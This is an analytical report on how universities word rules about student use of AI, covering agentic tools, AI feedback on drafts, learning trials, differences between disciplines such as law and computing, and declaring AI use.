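Rules about wording don't cover a student who hands the whole task to AI. Robert Morris University's August 2026 policy therefore lists agentic AI as a separate category, alongside generative AI, AI for analysis and prediction, and integrated AI. It defines agents as semi-autonomous systems that pursue complex goals with minimal human intervention, plan their own actions and use other tools. Students may not use them to complete any coursework unless the policy makes an exception. For instance, the policy notes that outside organisations hosting students may allow or require agents.

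A rule written only for chatbots usually assumes that a student asks for text and then submits it. With an agent, the student can skip both steps. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes a demonstration in which OpenAI's agent checked a to-do list on Canvas, took a quiz and wrote a short submission.

A rule such as "Do not submit text written by a chatbot" would cover a written submission but not a quiz completed by AI, because selecting an answer produces no text. Yeshiva's definition has a similar gap, since it covers software that "produces or transforms" content, which doesn't obviously include software that clicks through a quiz. The Prague University of Economics and Business' *Using AI in assessed assignments* names "intelligent agents" but forbids using them to "create work", so it is also unclear whether it covers quizzes.

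Naming individual products is no better as a coursework rule, because students can't tell from the list whether other products are allowed. Mid Sweden University's *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* bans three browsers from the university's operations, mainly for data security and legal compliance.

Robert Morris's broader definition has the opposite problem of covering too much. A chatbot's deep research mode plans many searches by itself, so the ban could apply to a student whose instructor had allowed AI for finding sources. Chapman's "Grammarly AI Agents" are called agents but are mainly writing assistants. A drafter could avoid both problems by adding a rule about actions: "No software may use the course website as you, answer questions there for you or submit your work." The policy would then need an exception for approved disability accommodations.

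Such a rule makes clear to honest students what is allowed, but a university can't enforce it by monitoring the course website. McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* acknowledges that this activity is currently undetectable there.

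## Feedback on drafts and help with understanding

Feedback on a draft shows a student how far it is from meeting the assignment's requirements while there is still time to improve it. It should also help the student notice similar problems without help next time. A chatbot can give such feedback and explain a theory or statistical method the student hasn't understood. With either use, the student can end up having the chatbot do the assignment.

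### From comments to a rewrite

Feedback can name a problem, suggest a remedy or supply the corrected text. Suppose the student writing about the 1918 influenza pandemic has drafted this:

> The first city closed its schools two weeks before the second, and fewer people died there. This proves that closing schools saved lives.

The student pastes it into a chatbot and asks three questions in a row.

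| Question | Possible reply | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| "What's wrong with this paragraph?" | "The second sentence claims more than the first can support." | Work out why, decide what to do about it, and revise |
| "How could I fix that?" | "Find out what else differed between the cities, and weaken the claim if you can't rule those differences out." | Find the differences, judge how much they matter, and revise |
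| "Can you show me?" | "The first city closed its schools earlier and had fewer deaths, but its population was also younger, so the closures may explain only part of the difference." | Check whether it is true |

Each question follows naturally from the reply before it, and a chatbot may offer an unrequested rewrite. By the end, the chatbot has identified the flaw, suggested another explanation and worded the conclusion. It has also introduced a possibly false claim about the cities' populations. The student could submit a more careful paragraph without understanding what was wrong with the original.

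An instructor can allow AI to suggest remedies but go no further by writing, "AI may point out problems in your draft and suggest what to do about them. It may not supply wording, claims or evidence." Without the words "claims or evidence", the rule would allow a suggestion such as "Argue that the first city had fewer deaths because its population was younger."

Level 3 of the revised AI Assessment Scale allows both feedback and drafting, so an instructor who wants to allow only feedback has to say so.

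Pointing out weaknesses can sometimes be too much help. One University of Hertfordshire module teaches students to appraise research plans, and its essay is meant to assess that skill, so a chatbot that lists a plan's weaknesses does the assessed work for the student.

### AI, teachers, peers and writing centres

Speed is the clearest advantage of AI feedback. A chatbot comments within seconds, at any hour and on as many drafts as the student likes. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) points out that teachers' comments are often late or too general to help with revision, partly because large classes leave little time for each student. A writing centre can offer a longer conversation about what the student meant to say, but the student usually has to book it in advance.

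Classmates may be less expert than a chatbot, but students who exchange drafts also learn by critiquing each other's work. *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025) describes peer feedback as a way for students to deepen their reflection by giving comments as well as receiving them. A student who has to explain why a classmate's paragraph is unconvincing practices finding problems, which students don't do if they only ask a chatbot for feedback.

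AI feedback can also be specific. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) studied 283 first-year humanities students in Estonia who wrote short weekly essays and ran each one through a chatbot of their choice, using a prompt from the course. The researchers had a language model rate how closely the feedback referred to the essay, and 99% of it scored 4 or 5 out of 5. But students complained more as the term went on. In the first week, 67% of their responses mainly described the feedback as giving usable suggestions or a clear next step, but by the thirteenth week only 43% did. In the twelfth week, 19% said that the chatbot had misread the essay or the task.

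The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test in which students rejected more than 40% of AI comments on their academic writing and less than 20% of instructors' comments, without knowing who had written them. A rejected comment isn't necessarily wrong, and current models are probably better. Lu and colleagues also report that language models, especially without explicit criteria, tend to concentrate on grammar where experts address the ideas. Students can reduce that problem by supplying the marking criteria, if their university lets them upload course materials.

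Comparisons of overall effectiveness don't agree either. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025) combined results from earlier studies in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*. According to a summary in Claire Labs' *How does AI compare to human feedback?*, students on average viewed AI feedback slightly less favourably than human feedback, by 0.20 standard deviations, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Assessing student perceptions and use of instructor versus AI-generated feedback* (2024) reports that, in a programming task, instructors' feedback led to larger gains in score than AI feedback and students found it more useful. The results may differ because "AI feedback" can come from anything between a bare request to a chatbot and a system built around one assignment's criteria.

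Lu and colleagues tested a system of the latter type in an introductory economics course at an American public university. The 354 students wrote two essays and revised each after receiving comments from a teaching assistant. The teaching assistant wrote the comments alone for one essay, and for the other saw AI suggestions for each marking criterion and could accept, edit or ignore them. The researchers randomly decided which students got the AI-assisted comments first.

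Students who received AI-assisted comments scored about 5 percentage points (half a standard deviation) higher on their final drafts, after adjustment for their first drafts. The comments were longer, averaging 286 words per essay against 157. However, the assistants didn't save time, and students did no better on a later test of the same economics material.

The scores should be read with some caution, because a language model marked the drafts using the same criteria and much the same method as the system that suggested the comments. An expert who checked 60 essays agreed with about 85% of the model's judgements. The trial is good evidence that AI can help a trained person comment on drafts. It is much weaker evidence about students using a chatbot alone, because someone who knew the course checked every comment before students received it.

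### Whether students act on the comments

Even good comments don't help students who ignore them. Alsaiari and colleagues compared three ways of offering AI help to 13,037 students at the University of Queensland, who were writing practice questions and other study materials for their classmates. In the first semester of 2025, students could request a list of AI comments. In the second semester, they got no comments but could ask an AI assistant for help. In the first semester of 2026, they again received comments, and the software prompted them to choose which suggestions to pursue and then discuss those with the assistant.

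| AI help offered | Drafts that students edited afterwards | Classmates' rating of the final version (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| List of comments | 14.1% | 4.19 |
| Optional assistant | 0.1% | 4.24 |
| Comments, selection and discussion | 26.2% | 4.33 |

Students opened the optional assistant for only 1% of drafts. Asking them to choose between suggestions seems to have helped, though they still left about three quarters of drafts unchanged.

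The gap between 14.1% and 26.2% probably exaggerates the difference between the two versions, because the researchers counted only immediate edits for the plain list but any later edit for the version with selection. Edits counted even if they didn't follow a suggestion. The researchers didn't assign students at random, and the newest group had a newer AI model. Work from the semester with the almost unused assistant also received slightly higher ratings than work from the semester with a list of comments, so differences between the semesters may matter as much as the feedback.

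The Estonian course shows another problem with feedback. Students had to submit each essay with the chatbot's feedback and a sentence or two on whether it was useful, but didn't have to revise anything. They called the feedback helpful 57% of the time, but those who found it helpful didn't write a more reflective essay the following week.

Karjus and colleagues also ran an AI detector on all the essays after the course, without identifying anyone. The share it classed as likely AI-generated rose from 8.5% in the first week to 40.3% in the last. The detector doesn't officially support Estonian, but it correctly classified all 50 purely human or purely AI texts that the researchers tried. The researchers suggest that once a course makes AI a normal part of a repeated, low-stakes task, students may also use it for the parts they were meant to do themselves. That is plausible, but there was no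 comparison course without AI feedback, and tiredness or boredom with weekly essays could also explain the rise.

### Practice with AI and tests without it

Whether AI explanations help students learn is a separate question from whether they improve students' current work. A school experiment made this difference hard to ignore. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report giving nearly a thousand students access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, while they practised mathematics. The trial covered four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

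One group practised with GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface. Another had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The control group had only textbooks and notes. During practice, GPT Base raised grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. When the researchers took the tools away, students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm.

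Good practice work can be a very poor sign of learning. Pupils using GPT Tutor did 127% better in practice, but once the tool was taken away they performed about the same as pupils who had used a textbook. These were school pupils solving mathematics problems over a few sessions, and undergraduates reading for an essay might respond differently. The age of the AI model may matter less. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no significant difference between model versions, though it mentions only ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4.

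Unrestricted help doesn't always do harm. 190 Research Blog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes a laboratory experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke with 334 university students preparing for an economics exam. Some had only textbook material, and others also had a tutor based on GPT-4. The tutor improved learning without reducing the effort students put into reading. The result may differ from the Turkish one because these students used AI to understand a text, while the Turkish pupils could use it to solve the problems they were supposed to be practising. That difference wouldn't explain why Rojas and colleagues found no detectable effect on exam scores in Massachusetts.

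Students may not notice when AI isn't helping. Stephenson and Armstrong include a case study of four groups of medical students who practised diagnosing virtual patients. One group had only the cases, one also had lecturers' feedback, one had an AI tool called Isabel Clinical Educator without feedback, and one had the tool with feedback from both it and lecturers. The students with AI and human feedback did best. Those with AI alone were the most confident but scored lowest, below even the students who had no help.

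The case study gives no sample size, scores or description of how the researchers formed the groups, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But if it is right, asking students whether a chatbot helped them understand something is a bad way to find out. A short question they have to answer without the chatbot would be better.

### The Chilean econometrics trial

If the way students use AI matters, teaching them to use it differently might improve learning. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested this in a compulsory econometrics course at a selective university in Chile. Gallegos built a version of ChatGPT from ten semesters of lecture notes, problem sets, exams and solutions, and made it available to every student.

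Before the midterm, a randomly chosen third of students received three emails encouraging them to use the assistant. Among the 303 students in the analysis, the emails raised the share who had used it from about half by 11 percentage points. Midterm grades rose by only 0.05 standard deviations, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

Before the final exam, Gallegos randomised the students again and sent about half of them three emails on how to use the assistant to learn. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning* describes suggested prompts that instructed the assistant to act as a tutor, go through ideas step by step without giving the final answer immediately, set practice questions, and help students find mistakes in their reasoning. Among 289 students, the emails raised exam grades by 0.22 standard deviations and the pass rate by 13 percentage points, from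 about 65% in the control group. The business students' exam had two parts, and their scores improved on questions that required written reasoning, with no detectable change on multiple-choice questions.

This is the most encouraging result for a university that wants a low-cost option, since the intervention was three emails, which are easy to send, and the trial used a real exam instead of a survey. Still, the gain is likely somewhere between almost nothing and about 0.4 standard deviations. The trial also didn't measure how well students worked with the assistant open. Since all students could use it, the trial compared guided with unguided access and didn't test the effect of having access at all.

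Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption, but the contrast between the two sets of emails is less certain than this conclusion implies. The midterm result is compatible with a gain of up to 0.28 standard deviations, which is more than the guidance achieved. The final exam also mattered more to students, because they had to pass the course to continue to the master's stage. The guidance emails increased use of the assistant by about as much as the earlier emails, so some of the benefit may have come from students using it more, as well as using it better.

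### The Toronto prompting trial

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, studied how much teaching it takes to change what students ask AI for. They randomly assigned all 1,024 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga to one of four lessons on prompts that ask AI to help someone learn, and analysed the 431 who completed every stage. By their criteria, a good prompt gives the AI the role of tutor, states the learner's level, includes the problem, identifies what the learner finds difficult, specifies what the AI must not give away and describes how it should teach.

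Students wrote prompts for an imaginary classmate who was stuck on a programming problem. Before the lesson, they averaged about 24%. The table shows how many percentage points they gained, first in a take-home test with chatbots available and then about six weeks later in a supervised paper exam without AI.

| Lesson | Typical time | Gain with AI available | Gain without AI, six weeks later | Final programming exam |
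|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder to use AI as a tutor | 1 minute | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Reading example prompts | 3 minutes | 39 | 15 | 70.8% |
| Choosing the parts of a prompt | 11 minutes | 45 | 17 | 69.1% |
| Choosing and writing the parts, with automated feedback | 37 minutes | 51 | 24 | 71.0% |

Students who had the longer lessons clearly learned more about writing such prompts, and they retained some of it. But the groups' final exam scores differed no more than would be expected by chance. Given these results, a gap of more than about 8 points between any two groups is unlikely, though a smaller benefit is possible.

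The gains warrant caution. Every group received some instruction, so the small improvement after the reminder might have happened without it in the seven weeks between the first test and the lesson. The scoring scheme also matched what the longer lessons taught, and writing a good prompt for an imaginary classmate isn't the same as using one under deadline pressure. Students who had seen only the reminder reported using AI for learning at least as often as the others.

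The three-minute version seems to offer instructors the most benefit for the least effort. A syllabus that tells students to use AI "for learning" could include an example prompt, though the trial gives no reason to expect that this would raise exam marks. The Chilean emails may have had a larger effect because they came just before an exam and pointed students to an assistant built for the course, but the two trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

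### What a rule can ask for

The evidence supports allowing AI feedback and explanations in most courses, with conditions that keep the main work with the student. For the influenza essay, the rule might read:

> Students must write a complete draft before showing any of it to AI. They may then ask it to identify problems and suggest remedies, but not to supply wording, claims or evidence. They must decide for themselves which suggestions to accept, and be ready to explain one they used and one they rejected.

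One condition is that students attempt the work before asking a chatbot for help. A student who has already tried to explain why the two cities differed can compare the chatbot's comments with that attempt. None of these trials tested this condition by itself, but it would remove the most obvious possible cause of the harm in the Turkish school, where students could use AI from the start of each practice problem.

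Students should ask AI only for comments on their drafts. They may not know how to do this, so the instructor should provide a prompt, such as "Name up to three places where my evidence doesn't support my claim. Suggest what I should check, but don't rewrite anything." The limit of three makes students more likely to consider each comment properly.

The Queensland results give some support for making students choose which suggestions to accept. A written explanation of their choices is weak evidence that they made them themselves, because a chatbot can write that too, as Karjus and colleagues point out. An instructor could instead set aside twenty minutes of class for students to bring their drafts and comments, mark the suggestions they accept, and tell a classmate why they rejected the others. This would also give students some of the practice in judging work that they lose when a chatbot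 replaces peer feedback.

Explanations need a similar limit, because asking for an explanation can produce an answer, just as asking for comments can produce a rewrite. "What does a standard error measure?" is a question about the course, while "Explain how to do question 3" will probably produce the answer to question 3. For graded problem sets, an instructor could let students ask about concepts and similar problems with different numbers, but not paste in the question itself. A student who is still stuck could ask for one hint, try again, and then take the problem to a teaching assistant.

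## Differences between disciplines

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for twenty lines of Python to plot how fast bacteria grow at different temperatures. In an introductory programming course, the chatbot has done the very work the student is being tested on. In a microbiology course, the student is there to design the experiment and interpret the curve, so it matters much less who wrote the code.

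Some instructors base their AI rules on what the course teaches. For *Wording Matters*, Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 instructors from universities across the United States. One ruled out AI summaries of the assigned texts in a reading and writing course because they bypass the skills the course teaches. Another thought that a ban suited courses where AI works against the learning goals, but that courses preparing students for the workplace should teach them to use it well.

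The table applies the same test to seven fields. "Core" means AI help would usually replace something the course teaches, and "incidental" means it usually wouldn't.

| Field | Outlining | Translation | Code generation | Data analysis | Grammar correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing courses | Core | Core if students must compose in English | Incidental | Incidental | Core where the course teaches editing |
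| Language learning | Incidental for beginners | Core | Incidental | Incidental | Core |
| Computing | Core for a program's design, incidental for a report | Incidental | Core for beginners, often incidental later | Core in data science | Incidental |
| Laboratory science | Incidental if the report has a fixed format | Incidental | Incidental outside computational courses | Core | Incidental |
| Law | Core | Core for the student's own writing, incidental for foreign sources | Incidental | Incidental | Core in legal writing |
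| Medicine | Core for a diagnostic plan | Incidental for reading | Incidental | Core in research training | Incidental |
| Business | Core for a case analysis | Incidental outside business communication | Incidental outside analytics | Core in finance and analytics | Incidental |

These are starting points, and a particular assignment can be an exception to any of them. "Data analysis" also covers several skills, so a biology instructor might let AI write the code for a statistical test but expect students to choose the test and explain the result.

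### What instructors restrict

*How Instructors Regulate AI in College* (Chirikov, 2026) used a language model to analyse 31,692 syllabuses that a large public university in Texas had published between 2021 and 2025. It found that by autumn 2025 instructors had relaxed their rules on AI in every discipline except the arts and humanities, and that their rules varied a great deal by task (Times Higher Education, *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds*, 2026).

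| Task | Policies that ban AI for it, among those that mention it |
|---|---|
| Drafting or revising | 79% |
| Reasoning and problem-solving | 65% |
| Coding and technical work | 20% |
| Editing or proofreading | 17% |

The 20% for coding covers only policies that mention coding, and an instructor outside computing who mentions it may well be giving permission. The figure therefore doesn't mean that four in five programming courses let students generate code. Most of these policies ban using AI for revising but allow it for editing, so a student who wants a chatbot to rephrase a sentence needs to know whether that counts as revising or editing.

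A much larger study found a similar divide between fields. *How exposed is higher education to Artificial Intelligence?* (Light, 2026) covers about 1.1 million syllabuses from colleges and universities, most of them in Texas, where the law requires public universities to post syllabuses. By autumn 2025, more than half of the syllabuses had an AI policy. Restrictions were more common in the humanities and social sciences than in business or in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

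The fields where AI can do most of the work don't always have the strictest rules. Light also used course descriptions to estimate how far each field teaches tasks that language models can speed up. Statistics, data science and computer science scored highest, ahead of English and the social sciences, yet STEM instructors restrict AI less.

Disciplines may differ for several reasons. Drafting is often the skill that a humanities course teaches, whereas a computing instructor may expect graduates to write code with AI at work. Courses assessed mostly by exams also have less need for a ban. Attitudes may matter too, since the College Board, an American education organisation, found that faculty in English, the humanities and the social sciences were generally more negative about generative AI than those in business and STEM. None of these studies can show how much each reason matters, so a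 ban on AI drafting by most history instructors is weak evidence that a particular history course should ban it.

Instructors in all fields changed their rules much more than their assessments. Light found that the weight of essays in course grades was only 11% lower in autumn 2025 than in 2022. The fields most exposed to AI shifted slightly towards exams, presentations and participation. Most unsupervised work therefore still counts towards grades.

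University guidance has also been less useful to some fields than to others. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (McDonald, Johri and colleagues, 2024) examined the guidance that 116 American research universities had published by late 2023. Most of the activities the universities suggested concerned writing. Only half of the universities mentioned code or STEM, and they did so vaguely.

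Departments have written a lot since then. But Mehreen and colleagues, who analysed 694 documents from 101 American universities, found nine recurring rules, none specifically about code, calculations or data. A chemistry student who reads that "AI-generated content" needs permission may not know whether that includes a fitted curve. A laboratory course could say: "AI may write code for your graphs. You must choose the analysis yourself, and AI may not create, fill in or alter any measurement." The rule on measurements matters because inventing them is fabrication, whatever the course's policy on AI.

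### Law

Law schools have some of the most detailed rules, which differ between schools. In May 2026, the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, announced that it would ban most AI use by default for its 1,120 students starting that summer, according to California Courts Newsroom's *UC Berkeley Law School bans most AI use following plagiarism issues* (2026). ABA Journal's *UC Berkeley Law School restricts use of AI by students* reports that students may not use AI in exams or for "conceptualizing, outlining, drafting, revising, translating or editing" any work submitted for credit. In research, they may use it only to identify sources. Professors can seek exemptions if they teach AI skills or want students to use AI in particular situations.

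Berkeley Law's AI policy is unusually clear because it gives examples of each activity it bans. LawSites' *In Banning AI, Is Berkeley Law Shortchanging Its Students* (2026) lists the examples. Asking AI to brainstorm a thesis is "prohibited conceptualizing", having it flag repetitive passages is "prohibited revising", and having it correct grammar is "prohibited editing".

Chris Hoofnagle, the law professor who proposed the ban, had seen questionable legal reasoning in a growing number of assignments. The policy's rationale is that future lawyers may need to use AI fluently, but they also need the skills to assess what it produces. TaxProf Blog's *UC Berkeley Law School Cracks Down on AI* (2026) quotes a similar defence of the policy, that students who can't analyse a case and build an argument won't recognise whether a language model has argued well.

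This is a good reason to stop a first-year student from having AI do their legal analysis, but a weaker reason to stop a third-year student from having it flag repetition. Berkeley could reply that editing and reasoning are hard to separate, and the AI models that reversed a student's claim while correcting grammar are some evidence for this. But letting AI point out errors but not correct them would avoid most of that problem.

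Seth Chandler, a law professor at the University of Houston, called the policy "awful" and urged other law schools not to copy it. LawSites asked in a headline whether the ban endangers students' future clients. It could do so if graduates first learn to check an AI-drafted memo while working on a real case. The exemptions allow courses to teach this skill, so the risk depends on how many students take such a course before graduating.

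Under Berkeley's policy, citing authorities that don't exist raises a presumption that the student used AI in a prohibited way. But students may use AI to find sources, and it can invent references during that search. A student who copied one without checking it has broken the duty to verify sources, but hasn't necessarily had AI draft anything. The clause needs rewording and could penalise the unverified citation instead.

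Columbia Law School's default differs most from Berkeley's in the help it allows with research and revision.

| Use of AI | Berkeley | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying sources | Allowed | Allowed |
| Summarising cases for research | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Criticising the student's argument | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Correcting grammar | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Translating the student's own writing for submission | Prohibited | Prohibited |
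| Composing the legal analysis | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Exams | Prohibited | Prohibited without the instructor's advance written permission |

An instructor at Columbia Law School can replace the default rule by putting another in the syllabus, while a Berkeley professor has to seek an exemption. Rules therefore probably vary more between courses at Columbia, and the school regards this variety as useful preparation for a profession with varied norms.

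Columbia's most useful rule bars AI from the "legal analysis, reasoning, or judgment that an assignment is designed to assess". The rule directly applies the test of core and incidental skills and would work in almost any discipline, but students can follow it only if the assignment sheet states what is being assessed.

The interim default in George Washington University Law School's *AI and Legal Technology in Academic Exercises Use Policy* forbids any use of AI that would be cheating or plagiarism if the AI were a person. Students therefore can't have AI compose the substance of their work without the professor's approval. This test is helpful when the AI would write a whole memo, because most students already know that a friend may not do that for them. It is less helpful for smaller kinds of assistance if the school's rules on human help are vague.

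Since early 2025, Case Western Reserve University's law school in Cleveland has required every first-year student to take a two-day AI seminar followed by an exam, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case Western Law Requires First-Year Students to Pass AI Seminar* (2025). The school later began requiring all first-year students to design and build a legal technology tool, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Paul Rose, Matt Salerno discuss school's AI curriculum* (2026). Several other law schools now require AI instruction. Suffolk University's, for example, made a generative AI track part of its first-year legal skills course from 2025–26. Suffolk University's *Suffolk Law Partners with Hotshot for Required AI Course* (2025) describes the track as custom-built for the school.

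Case Western's approach is closer to Berkeley's than it looks. Its dean, Paul Rose, also warns that relying too much on AI hinders analytical skills, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Paul Rose stresses the importance of AI literacy in curricula* (2026). A school could require the seminar and still ban AI from the first-year memo, because the seminar teaches students to use AI and the memo assesses whether they can reason without it. Neither school has published a comparison showing that its approach made students better lawyers or better users of AI.

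### Computing

Some computing courses aim to teach programming, while others use it for another purpose. Alpizar-Chacon, Keuning and colleagues (2025), in *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?*, surveyed 410 computing students at 23 Dutch institutions: 121 at research universities, 203 at vocational colleges and 86 at high schools. They asked the university and college students some questions about one course that involved programming. Of these students, 152 described a course meant to teach programming, and 120 described one that required programming but had another main goal.

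University students saw teachers of core programming courses as less positive about AI than teachers of courses where programming was only a tool. Among students who knew their teacher's attitude, none in a core programming course thought the teacher was mostly positive, compared with 26.8% in the other courses. In the core courses, 46.2% thought the teacher was mostly negative. Only 16.3% thought so in core programming courses at vocational colleges, perhaps because those colleges prepare students for jobs in which they will use AI.

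These figures describe students' impressions of what their teachers thought, and over a third of the university students didn't know. The researchers also recruited through teachers, mailing lists and social media, so the respondents may not be typical. Still, teachers seem warier of AI where it does what the course is meant to teach, which fits the test in the table.

Most students in the survey wanted AI allowed under certain conditions. They generally accepted it as a learning aid but not in exams or graded assignments, and some thought its use should depend on the course's goals. One university student would let people who can already program use AI to generate small pieces of code for a larger program, but not people who are still learning. Another opposed AI, saying it removes the hardest part of learning to program, which is debugging and becoming self-sufficient.

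A rule for beginners should take that second objection seriously. If the rule only forbids generating code, students could paste in a broken program and get back a working one. For a first course, an instructor could write: "AI may explain an error message or a concept. It may not write, complete or fix code that you submit." Students could practise debugging in a supervised lab, where staff can see who gets stuck.

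Later programming courses can allow more use of AI, but they also have to assess different skills. Kästner found in an upper-level course that making assignments harder isn't enough by itself. If students may generate routine code, instructors could grade them on whether they can explain the design in person, find a fault the instructor planted, or choose tests that would expose it.

Computing instructors may also want to define "small pieces". In the Dutch survey, 43% of university students thought it ethical to generate small parts of an assignment, but only 8.3% thought it ethical to generate the whole assignment and submit it after making sure they understood it. At the vocational colleges, the figures were 58.6% and 26.1%. An instructor who writes "you may use AI for parts of the code" will therefore have students who disagree about how much that allows. Naming the parts, such as the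 user interface or the code that reads a file, would be clearer.

Data science instructors seem to favour allowing AI only for designated activities. In *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty* (2026), 83.3% of faculty respondents allowed this if students disclosed it, 16.7% banned AI, and none allowed it everywhere. But the percentages suggest there were only about a dozen respondents, so the results are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

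### Writing and language courses

Students in a writing course are learning to write sentences and put them in order. An economics instructor can mark an essay's analysis and ignore its prose, but a composition instructor who ignores the prose has little left to mark. This is a good reason for many writing courses to keep strict rules on drafting and rephrasing while other fields relax theirs.

Writing courses need not restrict AI equally for every task. Suppose a first-year composition course teaches students to build an argument from several readings. Summarising the readings, planning the argument and drafting it are all core, while correcting a misplaced comma may be incidental. In an editing course, correcting commas may be the whole exercise. A department that used the same "writing" template for both courses would set the wrong rules for one of them.

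Language courses have to restrict uses of AI that almost every other course can allow. A Spanish student who writes a paragraph in English and has AI translate it has skipped the exercise. A student who writes in Spanish and has AI correct every verb has done more, but the instructor can no longer tell from the text which verb forms the student knows. Only 17% of the Texas policies on proofreading ban AI for it, but that figure is no guide for a Spanish instructor.

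A ban on all translation would go too far, because language students have always looked words up. An instructor could allow a dictionary or an AI tool for single words and short set phrases, and require students to compose the sentences themselves. Corrections are useful after the student has attempted a sentence, especially if the tool only marks where an error is. Instructors also need some in-class writing or conversation to find out what students can do unaided.

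The rule can change when language is not the main thing a course teaches. Students in an advanced seminar on Mexican history, for example, may read sources in Spanish and write about them in English. If the seminar aims to teach historical argument, using AI to translate a minor source may be acceptable, provided students check the passages their argument depends on. If the seminar also certifies that students can read Spanish archives, using AI to translate the source replaces a skill they are supposed to demonstrate.

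### Medicine and other accredited professions

Students in clinical courses handle information about real people, which they have no right to share as they please. If a nursing student on a hospital placement pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot to get a summary for a case report, the student passes confidential information to an outside company. An instructor's general permission to use AI can't authorise that, even if the summary itself would be an acceptable study aid.

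Medical and health units have published a lot on AI, supplying 72 documents from 40 universities in Mehreen and colleagues' collection, more than any other source except teaching centres and provosts' offices. Confidentiality seems easy for people in other courses to overlook. Although 92 of the 101 universities told students not to share sensitive information with AI, only 2 of the 20 instructors and 5 of the 20 students interviewed chose to discuss that rule. None of the instructors were in medicine, so clinical teachers might have answered differently.

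Columbia's rules for its law clinics, where students work for real clients, are a good model for placements. Students may not enter confidential client information into an AI tool without express permission from the instructor or placement supervisor. Because confidentiality is hard to judge, they should treat all client information as confidential unless told otherwise.

A medical or nursing school could adapt this as follows: "Do not enter anything about a real patient into an AI tool, even with the name removed, unless your placement supervisor has approved that tool for that purpose." The rule covers records without names because a rare diagnosis, an age and a date of admission can be enough to identify someone. Students who want AI help with clinical reasoning can use invented cases.

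Accreditation affects how courses assess students. An accreditor decides whether a degree meets a profession's standards, usually by specifying what graduates must be able to do. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education, which accredits American medical schools, expects them to include direct observation when assessing clinical skills such as taking a patient's history. This requirement applies however much AI a school permits in essays. A university that relaxes its default rule on AI should therefore check that its accredited courses still assess the required abilities in a form the accreditor accepts.

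Hospitals may expect new doctors to use AI, but that doesn't determine how medical schools should assess students. The case study with virtual patients suggested that students may misjudge how well they diagnose with AI. A wrong diagnosis can also do much more harm than a weak essay, so it is sensible to test students' diagnostic skills without AI before testing them with it.

Business degrees often include both courses that need supervised assessment and courses that can allow generative AI. An accounting module that exempts graduates from a professional exam may need a supervised assessment that a marketing module doesn't. The marketing instructor might let students generate twenty slogans with AI and mark how well the students test the slogans on customers.

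### Restricting early and permitting later

Many of these rules imply that students should first learn a skill without AI and may delegate it later in their degree. Columbia expects some instructors to limit or prohibit AI, particularly in the first year, so that students develop specific skills. The Dutch student who would allow generated code only for people who can already program made the same point.

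The best argument for restricting beginners' use of AI is that students need the same skills to check AI's work as to do the work themselves. A student who has written and debugged a hundred small programs has some chance of noticing when generated code fails on an empty file. The Turkish school trial gives some support for restrictions, but the harm came mainly from unrestricted help, not from hints. The trial therefore supports preventing AI from giving beginners the answers, but doesn't show that they should avoid AI altogether.

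No study described here compares students who started using AI early in a degree with similar students who started late. The order is a reasonable inference from how skills build on each other. Universities could test it by varying the rules between sections of the same course and giving all the students the same supervised assessment a year later.

A first-year ban also has a practical problem, which is that many students already use AI when they arrive. In the Dutch survey, only 25% of the high-school computing students said they had never used it when they weren't supposed to. Under a ban with no explanation, students have to give up a habit without knowing what they would gain. That is a reason to teach AI use alongside the restrictions, as Columbia plans to do with AI modules in some first-year courses. A first-year programming course could spend one session on finding errors in generated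 code and still require students to write their own code for assignments.

A department can tie permission to use AI to demonstrated skill, as in Deakin's reverse scaffolding, rather than to year of study. Year of study is a crude guide because a final-year physicist may be taking a first course in Japanese, and a first-year student may have programmed for years. In computing, students who pass a supervised test on writing loops and functions could use AI to generate that kind of code in later modules, while still writing whatever the new module teaches themselves. The test has to come early enough for those who fail it to practise and try again.

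In professional degrees, some rules should become stricter as students progress, while others relax. A third-year nursing student may have earned the right to use AI to organise a literature review, but is also starting to see patients' records and has to protect them. First-year students work from textbook cases, so they don't have that responsibility.

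## Wording the rules and declaring AI use

The wording of an AI rule can affect whether students follow it and whether they are honest about what they did. A November 2026 study by Mehreen and colleagues examined how 101 American universities word their rules and how students and instructors react to them.

An AI agent searched the universities' websites and collected 694 policies, guides and sample syllabus statements. The researchers annotated 150 by hand and found nine recurring rules. Other agents, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then used 432 hand-marked examples to look for the same rules in the whole collection. One researcher checked 342 of the agents' labels and agreed with 331, but nobody checked how many passages the agents missed.

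| Rule | Universities (of 101) | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Check with the instructor before using AI | 101 | 2,508 |
| Students answer for errors, bias or unethical content in AI output | 98 | 1,420 |
| Disclose AI use | 96 | 1,841 |
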